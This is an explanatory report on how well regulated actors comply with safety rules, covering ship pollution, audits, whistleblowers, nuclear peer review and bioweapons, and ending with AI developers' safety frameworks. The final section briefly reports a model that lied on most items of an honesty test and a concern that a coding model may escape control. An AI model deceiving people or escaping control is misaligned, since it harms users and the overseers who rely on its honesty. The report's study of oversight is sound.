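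An easily checked rule that covers only one of several causes of harm will not prevent harm from the others. Mitchell estimates that deliberate discharges from tankers made up only about a quarter of all oil pollution at sea, so perfect compliance with the ballast rule would not have prevented most of it, including the waste from engine rooms. A rule will also fail if operators can satisfy it without behaving safely, as the crews with bypass pipes did. MARPOL kept its discharge limits alongside the equipment rule, so a crew that pumps oil past a working separator is still breaking the law, but detecting the breach requires finding out what the crew did at sea.

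## Can inspectors, auditors and insiders be relied on to report breaches?

When a ship's engineers pump oil past a working separator, other people on board often know. The authorities will find out only if someone with access has a reason to tell them. That person may be a government inspector, a private auditor or a crew member, and all three can have reasons to keep quiet.

### When the factory pays its auditor

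A regulator with too few inspectors can require companies to hire auditors, private specialists who check compliance. Companies nearly always choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports a breach may lose the client, and a reputation for leniency attracts more business. Financial auditors work under this conflict of interest, and outside evaluators who test models for AI companies may face it too.

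The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. The scheme had sensible safeguards, such as limiting an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and letting the regulator bar auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking all the required measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost roughly 40,000. An auditor who took every measurement for the average fee would have lost about 16,000 rupees, so many auditors probably skipped some.

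The researchers worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for the new scheme. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half. The other 240 plants kept hiring auditors as before.

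At the plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Repeat measurements found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of plants at 75 to 100% of the limit, which makes a plant look legal without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new scheme, this share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

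Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly for the plants under the new scheme. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain all of the improvement.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme than in the comparison group. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The difference is partly due to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though those plants' records suggest the readings were genuine.

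However, the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the regulator's penalties probably explain why. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for plants at up to one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where a bad result was likely to bring a heavy penalty.

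The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Auditors' pollution readings jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise when they started. The experiment's two years may also be too short for auditors to start colluding with the colleges that check them. Honest auditors can't report breaches at plants that don't let them in, and about 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in the first year. The dirtiest plants have the most reason not to file.

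Gujarat later changed its scheme in response to the study, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India has since introduced national rules for environmental auditors. These assign audits at random, according to Govindarajan's *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. But Mongabay India reports that companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave fees to later government guidelines. Random assignment stops a factory from choosing a lenient auditor, but a factory that still pays the auditor can pay late or dispute the fee when it dislikes the findings.

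### Sending inspectors more often

The same four economists also tested whether more government inspections would help (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the rate of inspection at some plants, assigning the extra visits at random, and compliance at those plants rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra inspections did so little because they went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Using a model based on the experiment, the researchers estimate that the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. Random inspections mostly reach plants that are clean or moderately over the limit, and the audit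 study found that this regulator seldom imposes its harshest penalties on moderate offenders.

Random inspections are the best way to estimate how many plants break the rules, but a regulator trying to reduce pollution with a fixed number of visits should use its inspectors' knowledge to choose which plants to visit. Regulators often find it hard to add visits. Mongabay India reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in 2025.

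Discretion also lets inspectors avoid a plant because its owner is a friend or has bribed them. A regulator could reduce this risk by letting inspectors choose most visits and selecting a few at random. If the random visits keep finding serious breaches at plants that one inspector never chooses, her supervisor has good reason to ask why.

The threefold advantage may be much smaller for low-visibility activities, because a regulator with no information can do no better than choose at random. The researchers judged the regulator's information on pollution to be poor, even though a factory has a chimney, a drain and a history of readings.

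### Rewards for crew members

Ships must keep an oil record book, a log of what the crew does with oily waste. The United States usually can't prosecute a foreign ship for dumping oil in distant waters, but it can prosecute the crew for bringing a false record book into an American port. Prosecutors must then show that the book is false, which people who work in the engine room can do most easily.

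Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties for violations*, a judge may give up to half of a criminal fine for ship pollution to the person whose information led to the conviction. In one case, four crew members shared about $500,000, half of the fines imposed for a false record book. According to Pollock Cohen's *Act to Prevent Pollution on Ships*, whistleblowers were involved in 76% of successful cases under this law between 1993 and 2017, and the average award was 28.8%. Pollock Cohen is a law firm with an interest in promoting such claims. Its figures cover only successful cases, so they cannot show what share of illegal discharges people report.

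An engineer who expects reporting to cost her $200,000 in future earnings, and who thinks there is a one in four chance of a conviction, would need an award of at least $800,000 to make reporting worthwhile financially. If the award is 28.8% of the fine, the fine would have to be about $2.8 million. A reward may therefore do little to persuade someone who knows about a minor breach or works where fines are small. Many people would report for less because they object to the dumping, and some would not report for any amount.

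### The Princess Cruises case

In August 2013 a newly hired engineer on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* learned that the crew had used a bypass pipe, or "magic pipe", to discharge oily waste off the coast of England. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping* reports that the crew discharged 4,227 gallons (about 16,000 litres) about 23 miles from shore. Meanwhile, engineers ran clean seawater through the ship's monitoring equipment, which produced a false digital record of a legal discharge.

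The engineer photographed the pipe and reported it to the British maritime authorities, who passed the evidence to the U.S. Coast Guard. FEDagent's *Princess Cruises Faces $40M Penalty for ‘Deliberate Pollution’* says he quit when the ship docked in Britain.

Senior engineers suspected that someone had informed the authorities, so they took the pipe apart and told the crew to lie. Inspectors boarded the ship in England and again in New York that September, and some of the crew lied to them both times. The chief engineer held a sham meeting to look into the allegations, where he held up a sign reading "LA is listening" because managers in Los Angeles might hear the engineers through a recorder in the room. Without the photographs, inspectors would have found a working separator, a tidy digital record and crew members who denied any wrongdoing.

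Princess agreed in 2016 to plead guilty to seven felonies, and in April 2017 a judge in Miami imposed a $40 million penalty, then the largest ever for deliberate pollution from a ship. She awarded the engineer $1 million, or 2.5% of the total. The legal limit of half applies only to fines under the ship pollution law, so the 2.5% isn't directly comparable with the 28.8% average.

The case is good evidence that an insider can expose what inspectors miss. Cruden says in *Assistant Attorney General John C. Cruden Delivers Remarks* that it involved five ships that had done business in as many as 25 American districts and ports. The case is weaker evidence that rewards make people come forward, because the engineer first went to the British authorities, and an American court made the award more than three and a half years later.

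The *Caribbean Princess* had been making illegal discharges since 2005. If ten people in the engine room knew at any time, and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting in a given year, the chance that nobody would report for eight years would be less than 2%. Either each person's real chance of reporting was much lower or their decisions were not independent. Both are likely, since the officers who ordered the dumping also supervised the people who knew about it.

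The judge sentenced Princess to five years of probation, with outside audits and a court-appointed monitor. While on probation, the company undermined the audits by sending undisclosed teams to prepare its ships before the auditors arrived. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty* reports a further $20 million penalty for probation violations, which the department attributes to senior management at the parent company, Carnival. Princess later paid another $1 million for failing to maintain an independent office for internal investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of Probation*.

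### Retaliation and false claims

Insiders have good reason to fear reporting. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found in their study of corporate fraud that 82% of the employees named as whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These are the employees' own accounts, and people who stayed anonymous may have fared better. But colleagues who hear such stories will reasonably expect the same treatment.

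Many countries forbid employers to punish whistleblowers. These laws help someone with a permanent job and a clear record of what happened, but a sailor on a short contract is harder to protect. The company can decline to rehire him instead of dismissing him, and he would have to prove why. Witnesses on foreign ships can also end up stranded in the United States, and $1 million of the Princess penalty went to a fund that supports them. A reward can compensate for a career the law can't protect, but it comes late and only if the case succeeds.

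American employees who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, which makes rewards much more common in healthcare than in most industries. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees brought 41% of the healthcare frauds in their sample to light, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so the comparison does not prove that rewards caused the extra reports. The researchers also found no evidence that the stronger rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits, which counts against the usual objection that rewards encourage people to invent or exaggerate breaches.

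The ship pollution law also discourages false reports because it pays informants only if their information leads to a conviction or a civil penalty. Investigators can check a claim by looking for marks where a pipe was attached and comparing the record book with the amount of waste in the tanks. A weak claim can still harm an honest owner, who may lose money while investigators hold the ship to check it. A defence lawyer can also tell the jury that the main witness stands to receive a large reward if the verdict is guilty.

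A more serious problem is that rewards can encourage people to delay reporting. A sailor who sees oil being dumped illegally near Africa may say nothing until the ship reaches an American port, where he can earn an award, and the crew may dump more oil in the meantime. The law lets judges decide the amount, so they could discourage avoidable delay by reducing the award. However, a sailor may have no safe way to report while at sea.

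### How a company can silence each source

| Source | What they can see | Whom they depend on | How a company can silence them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Equipment, records and conditions during a visit | The government, for staff, money and legal powers | Hide the evidence, bribe them, or lobby for fewer inspections |
| Auditors | Much the same, often in more technical detail | Whoever chooses and pays them | Hire someone more lenient, or prepare the site before they arrive |
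| Insiders | Daily conduct, orders and the making of false records | The employer, for wages and references | Threaten or dismiss them, or keep them from learning about the breach |

A company will find it harder to silence inspectors, auditors and insiders together than any one of them, provided that they do not all depend on it. Gujarat's auditors reported more honestly when someone other than the companies they audited paid them and checked their readings. The British and American inspectors had photographs from an engineer who had already left the ship. An insider also needs someone outside the organisation who can test the claim. If the allegation goes back to the accused organisation for investigation, as with the Mars 2020 disclosures, it may never be checked independently.

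Insiders are least dependable when very few people know about the breach. If 30 people know about an illegal pipe, any one of them can report it with some hope of staying anonymous, but if only three know, the chief engineer will soon work out who reported it. All three may also have helped to install it.

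## Does it help to have few actors?

There are two reasons to expect better compliance in a small field. With fewer actors, there are fewer chances for somebody to break the rule. The actors should also find it easier to watch one another and respond to a breach.

### Fewer chances for a breach

Suppose each actor has a 2% chance of breaking a rule in a given year, independently of the others. With n actors, the chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10% for 5 actors and 98% for 200. To bring the chance for 200 actors down to 10%, each would have to cut its chance of a breach from 2% to about 0.05%.

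This difference matters most when a single breach could be a disaster. But the comparison assumes that a large actor is no more likely to break the rule than a small one. If five big laboratories run as many experiments as 200 small ones, and each experiment carries the same risk, concentrating the work does not make a breach less likely. Breaches may also not be independent. For example, if all five laboratories buy the same faulty air filter, they will all break the rule at once.

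### Repeated dealings

Actors in a small field also have to keep dealing with one another. Suppose a breach brings a single gain of g. The others detect it with probability q and respond by withdrawing their cooperation, which costs the offender L in every later period. Let d be the weight that the offender gives to the next period compared with this one. The later losses are then worth dL + d²L + d³L and so on, which adds up to dL/(1 − d). The breach does not pay when

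g ≤ qdL/(1 − d).

With g = 3, L = 1 and d = 0.9, the later losses are worth 9, so q must be at least one third to deter a breach. This is the same deterrence inequality as before, but the penalty is a damaged relationship, which no regulator has to impose.

The result depends heavily on patience. If d falls to 0.75, the later losses are worth only 3, and only certain detection will deter the breach. Actors have a low d if they are about to leave the field, or if they expect to win a race this year and not need their rivals afterwards. Slow detection also weakens deterrence. If the others take five extra periods to notice, the losses are worth about 5.3, and q must be at least 56%.

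Having few actors can raise both q and L. Each of five companies can watch the other four and would suffer from losing the goodwill of any one of them. Among 200 companies, most are strangers, and each can leave it to others to punish an offender. But a small number doesn't guarantee a high q. If outsiders can't see the work and q is 5%, any breach that gains more than 0.45 leaves the actor better off, however few actors there are.

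### Peer inspection in American nuclear power

The best case for having few actors comes from American nuclear power. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Three decades later, after an oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

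At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They spent two weeks at the plant and another three or four weeks on preparation and review. Someone who runs a similar reactor will probably notice shortcuts that a government inspector would miss.

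INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO announced only the sites that had earned a 1.

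The grades also affected utilities' insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer could see them and charged better sites less. The insurer required each owner to belong to INPO or prove it had equivalent oversight, and no owner had ever left. In the inequality above, peer inspection raises q, while the insurance and the meeting of chief executives raise L.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* treats this self-regulation as a surprising success. The title describes the utilities' position after Three Mile Island, when another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Each utility therefore had a selfish reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country.

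Utilities could also share information more easily than most companies can. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* points out that oil companies would worry about exposing trade secrets, and that collective action by their executives raises more antitrust concerns than it does among regulated utilities. The oil industry is also more fragmented and uses more varied technology. Weak competition and similar technology may therefore explain INPO's success as much as the small number of utilities does.

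### The regulator behind INPO

INPO has never had to rely on peer pressure alone. It meets with the NRC, the federal regulator, four times a year and notifies the NRC of serious problems at particular plants.

INPO's best-known success needed the NRC's help. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but this peer pressure failed for more than two years, until the NRC shut the plant down in 1987. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. *Changing Business as Usual* describes the affair as the moment when the industry learned that INPO had clout.

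The same commission describes how another American regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme from 2004. The SEC was the main supervisor of only five of them. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others had failed to prepare for a fall in house prices. The banks had no equivalent of INPO's inspection teams, and each had good reason to hide its weaknesses from the other four.

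The NRC's backing for INPO has become less certain. According to *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, the Center on Global Energy Policy's summary of a February 2026 discussion, developments over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence. Geiger (2026), in *The transformation of the NRC*, writes that the agency's membership, mandate and relationship with the executive branch changed more in 2025 than in any comparable period in four decades. If utilities stopped expecting the NRC to act on a bad report, INPO would lose much of its leverage over them.

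### How much credit does INPO deserve?

American reactors have become more reliable since the 1980s. *Changing Business as Usual* reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in what it calls "collective radiation accident rates". NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (May 2026), which INPO partly wrote, adds that the number of stations with low grades has fallen substantially. The fall in shutdowns is better evidence, because INPO awards the grades itself and keeps them confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the plants have improved or INPO has become more generous.

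Ellis, a former head of INPO, says it works partly because of its confidentiality and its independence from its board and members. Confidentiality probably makes utilities more open with inspectors. The claim of independence is harder to accept, because the board consists mainly of executives from the companies that INPO inspects.

These figures also measure how well plants run, which is not quite the same as compliance. INPO discourages box-ticking and judges plants against a standard of excellence, so a plant could satisfy every NRC rule and still get a poor grade.

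Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there is no comparison group to show how the industry would have done without it. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had a commercial reason to prevent shutdowns because a reactor earns money only when it runs. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities' own teams "the bulk of the credit" and names three other industry bodies that helped. The 2011 commission concluded only that INPO "does appear to have helped", and the evidence supports little more than that.

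INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The leak had gone on for years, despite visits from both INPO and the NRC. The owner later accepted that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the plant's condition, and paid $28 million.

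INPO now concentrates on weaker plants. Since 2021 it has alternated full peer reviews with smaller visits by a team of four, which grows if the plant's performance raises concerns. This is a sensible use of experts' time, but it makes a serious fault at a plant with a good record easier to miss.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the strongest evidence against relying on a small number of actors. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It now binds 189 states and still has no inspectorate (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). In the 1970s, though, only a handful of states were capable of a large weapons programme. Three of them, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, were the treaty's depositaries, the governments that keep its official records.

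The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its programme. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed weapons alongside the military's own laboratories. The Soviet programme became the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people to work on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

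The United States and the Soviet Union watched each other more closely than perhaps any other pair of states, but breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention were hard to detect. A plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, especially from a satellite. The treaty also allows research for defence, so even a visitor who saw anthrax in a laboratory would have had to work out what it was for.

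The Soviet Union's record on another treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences, shows how much visibility mattered. The treaty allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built one deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk, and American satellites spotted it in 1983. The United States complained for years and made further arms agreements conditional on its removal. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. Both cases involved the same two countries, but satellites could not photograph the contents of a fermentation tank.

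Soviet officials also told their scientists that the Americans were secretly continuing their own programme. A government that believes this has little to lose from discovery, because it thinks the other side has already stopped cooperating. In the inequality, both L and q are then close to zero. Inspections could have caught the Soviet breach and corrected this mistaken belief.

In a chapter excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the military analyst Paul Scharre counts the treaty banning biological weapons among the bans that have fared better, though others consider it a failure. He argues that arms control was easier in the Cold War because there were only two great powers, and that states hold back mainly because they fear retaliation in kind. Fear of retaliation explains well why armies refrain from using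 a weapon, since a country knows when it has been attacked. It explains much less about secret production, because a rival can't retaliate for something it hasn't discovered.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the treaty much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. The treaty may well have helped, but many armies also had little use for a weapon that could infect their own troops.

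### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples and notes showing that the victims had inhaled the spores.

Some people knew much more about the accident than others. The Soviet military knew what had happened. American intelligence had strong suspicions by early 1980, and the United States raised the matter with Moscow, which again blamed contaminated meat. Outside experts were divided. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the ban, thought the Soviet explanation plausible.

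The treaty offered no good way to settle the question. A state that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation. No state used this procedure until 2022, when Russia made allegations about laboratories in Ukraine but did not win enough votes for an investigation.

Proof came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then went to the city with a team that worked out where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, and livestock had died further along the same line. The team published its findings in 1994, 15 years after the outbreak.

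Even the correct explanation would have exposed only one facility. Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. By then the programme had been breaking the treaty for well over a decade.

### Verification talks in 2026

Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections and declarations to the treaty. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. A working group set up in 2022 has returned to the question of verification, and it held its ninth session in Geneva in August 2026.

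CBW Events reports that by the end of that session, delegations had agreed 93.5% of the group's draft report, either formally or informally. A verification system is much further off than this figure suggests. The section on verification mostly concerns what another working group should discuss, and delegations still disagree over whether any arrangements could be legally binding. The United States has questioned that wording. All the agreement is also provisional, so if the report as a whole fails, no state has to stand by the parts it accepted.

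The group works by consensus, so any of the treaty's members can block the report. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), states also remain deeply divided over controls on exports of biological materials and technology. The United Nations' *Session Program* schedules the tenth session, the group's last, for 7–11 December 2026. A conference of all the members will consider the results in 2027, and the one after that is not due until 2032.

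Three governments could probably have agreed on an inspection system more quickly than 189 can, but the three that led the negotiations in the early 1970s chose to leave inspections out.

### Agreeing and complying in small fields

Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for cases in which scientists or companies had limited a dangerous technology with little help from government. From 20 leads, Loke chose six that seemed relevant to AI and had enough information to study. A small group, an obvious danger and the threat of regulation were among the factors that seemed to make such efforts more likely.

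The survey is mostly about why people start to govern themselves, and gives much less evidence on whether they follow their own rules. Loke also warns that the ratings were subjective and that six cases, several of them from biotechnology, are too few to generalise from confidently.

Physicists' efforts to keep nuclear research secret in 1939 and 1940 show why agreement and compliance need separate evidence. In 1939, Leo Szilard wanted colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear chain reactions so that Germany could not use their results. The field was small enough for him to approach many of the leading scientists. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its results, which left other groups little reason to keep the same facts secret. The effort succeeded in 1940, after the American National Academy of Sciences organised a system for journals to withhold sensitive papers.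 Editors could stop a paper even if its author wanted to publish it, and any breach would have been visible in print.

Molecular biologists reached agreement more smoothly. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, they settled on precautions for combining DNA from different organisms, and the NIH Guidelines then made these binding on grant holders. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing other groups to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the clones when they realised their mistake. The public learned of the breach that September from the journal *Science*. Competition made the rules hard to keep even in a small field that had recently agreed on them.

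Companies that make DNA to order can also reach agreement easily, because four of them controlled 80% of the market when Loke wrote. They agreed to screen customers and orders, partly because large pharmaceutical companies pressed them to. But even if all four complied perfectly, a customer they refused could still try to buy a dangerous sequence from the companies that supply the other 20%.

Small groups seem to agree on rules more easily, but their record on compliance is much less encouraging. The US nuclear operators in INPO had inspectors, an insurer and a regulator to make them comply. The five Antarctic whaling nations and the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention had nothing comparable, and the Soviet Union, which belonged to both groups, cheated on a huge scale in each.

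### Actors that nobody can replace

A small field also makes severe penalties harder to impose. Closing one of a country's 200 similar factories cuts their total output by 0.5%, but closing one of five cuts it by 20%. An owner of one of the five may reasonably doubt that the regulator would ever close the factory, just as a big university may doubt that NIH would cut off all its grants.

When an industry has few firms, prosecutors may hesitate to bring a case that could destroy one of them. In 2002 an American court convicted Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, of obstructing justice in the Enron fraud case. The firm collapsed, although the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. In 2005 prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG, one of the remaining four, over illegal tax shelters. KPMG admitted wrongdoing and paid $456 million, but prosecutors agreed to drop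 the criminal charge if the firm met certain conditions. Many observers thought prosecutors were cautious because another conviction could have left large companies with only three firms to audit them.

Governments can be just as reluctant to confront each other. After Pasechnik's defection, the United States and Britain complained to Moscow privately and kept the matter out of the news. At the time, they wanted Mikhail Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and cuts to nuclear and conventional weapons, which no other government could give them.

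Regulators sometimes hesitate to shut down an actor even when it is replaceable. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency did so in large part to spare the owner the cost. The country had more than a hundred reactors, so closing one for a few weeks would not have endangered the electricity supply.

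Penalties aimed at managers avoid some of this difficulty. The executives responsible for Peach Bottom lost their jobs, and the plant reopened under new management. Replacing a chief executive is much easier than replacing a power station, and the threat of dismissal worries the person who makes the decisions.

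## Do AI developers keep the safety rules they are under?

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and any of them would be hard to replace. As of December 2026, these frontier developers are under four main sets of safety rules, and a fifth takes effect in January. The companies have a lot of influence over what most of these rules require.

### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | What developers must do | What a breach can cost |
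|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and the 2024 Seoul commitments | Test for dangerous capabilities and apply the safeguards they have promised | Public criticism |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Monitor their models and work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Public criticism |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
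| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and possibly access to the European market |

The first safety rules for AI developers were their own safety frameworks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American developers promised governments that they would maintain and follow their frameworks, as Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group The Midas Project.

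Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (also called xAI) and Nvidia signed the White House accord, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

SB 53 gives the frameworks some legal force. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it places the most extensive duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

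California's law is weaker on checking compliance. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and incident reporting. But the law's author left out the third-party audits he had proposed in an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

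Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These state laws may not last, because the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state rules on AI.

The EU has stronger powers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

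### What the scorecards measure

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on these commitments, based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was only just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model), with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

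A company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it in public, so a zero did not necessarily mean that its weights were easy to steal. The score measures disclosure better than it measures conduct. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, graded eight companies in its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, and the best grade was a C+. The grades reflect both how good the companies' precautions are and whether they keep their promises, so a company that followed a weak framework perfectly could still get a low grade.

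Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to an international expert report that Gallagher cites. The same experts found that outsiders had rarely assessed whether companies complied with these frameworks.

### Breaking a rule, reading it narrowly and rewriting it

The Midas Project has published evidence on four disputed cases, which show different ways a company can depart from a promise. The cases can't show how often developers keep their promises, because the project looks for failures.

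The clearest breach is xAI's. In August 2025 it published a framework that barred it from releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. According to Gallagher, the rule contained no such exception, and she argues that a model that works on code by itself may be more likely to escape control. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, only one percentage point below the limit.

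Whether Google followed its safety framework depends on facts that outsiders could not check. The framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released a version of Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after Deep Think came out, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document, which led The Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If Google did run the extra tests in time, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model and failed only to publish the results.

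In February 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that, under OpenAI's own rule, this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. OpenAI also says that it has no robust way to measure that kind of independence. If nobody can establish that a model has it, then under OpenAI's reading the company may never have to apply the safeguards.

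In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if a model reached certain capabilities before the matching safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

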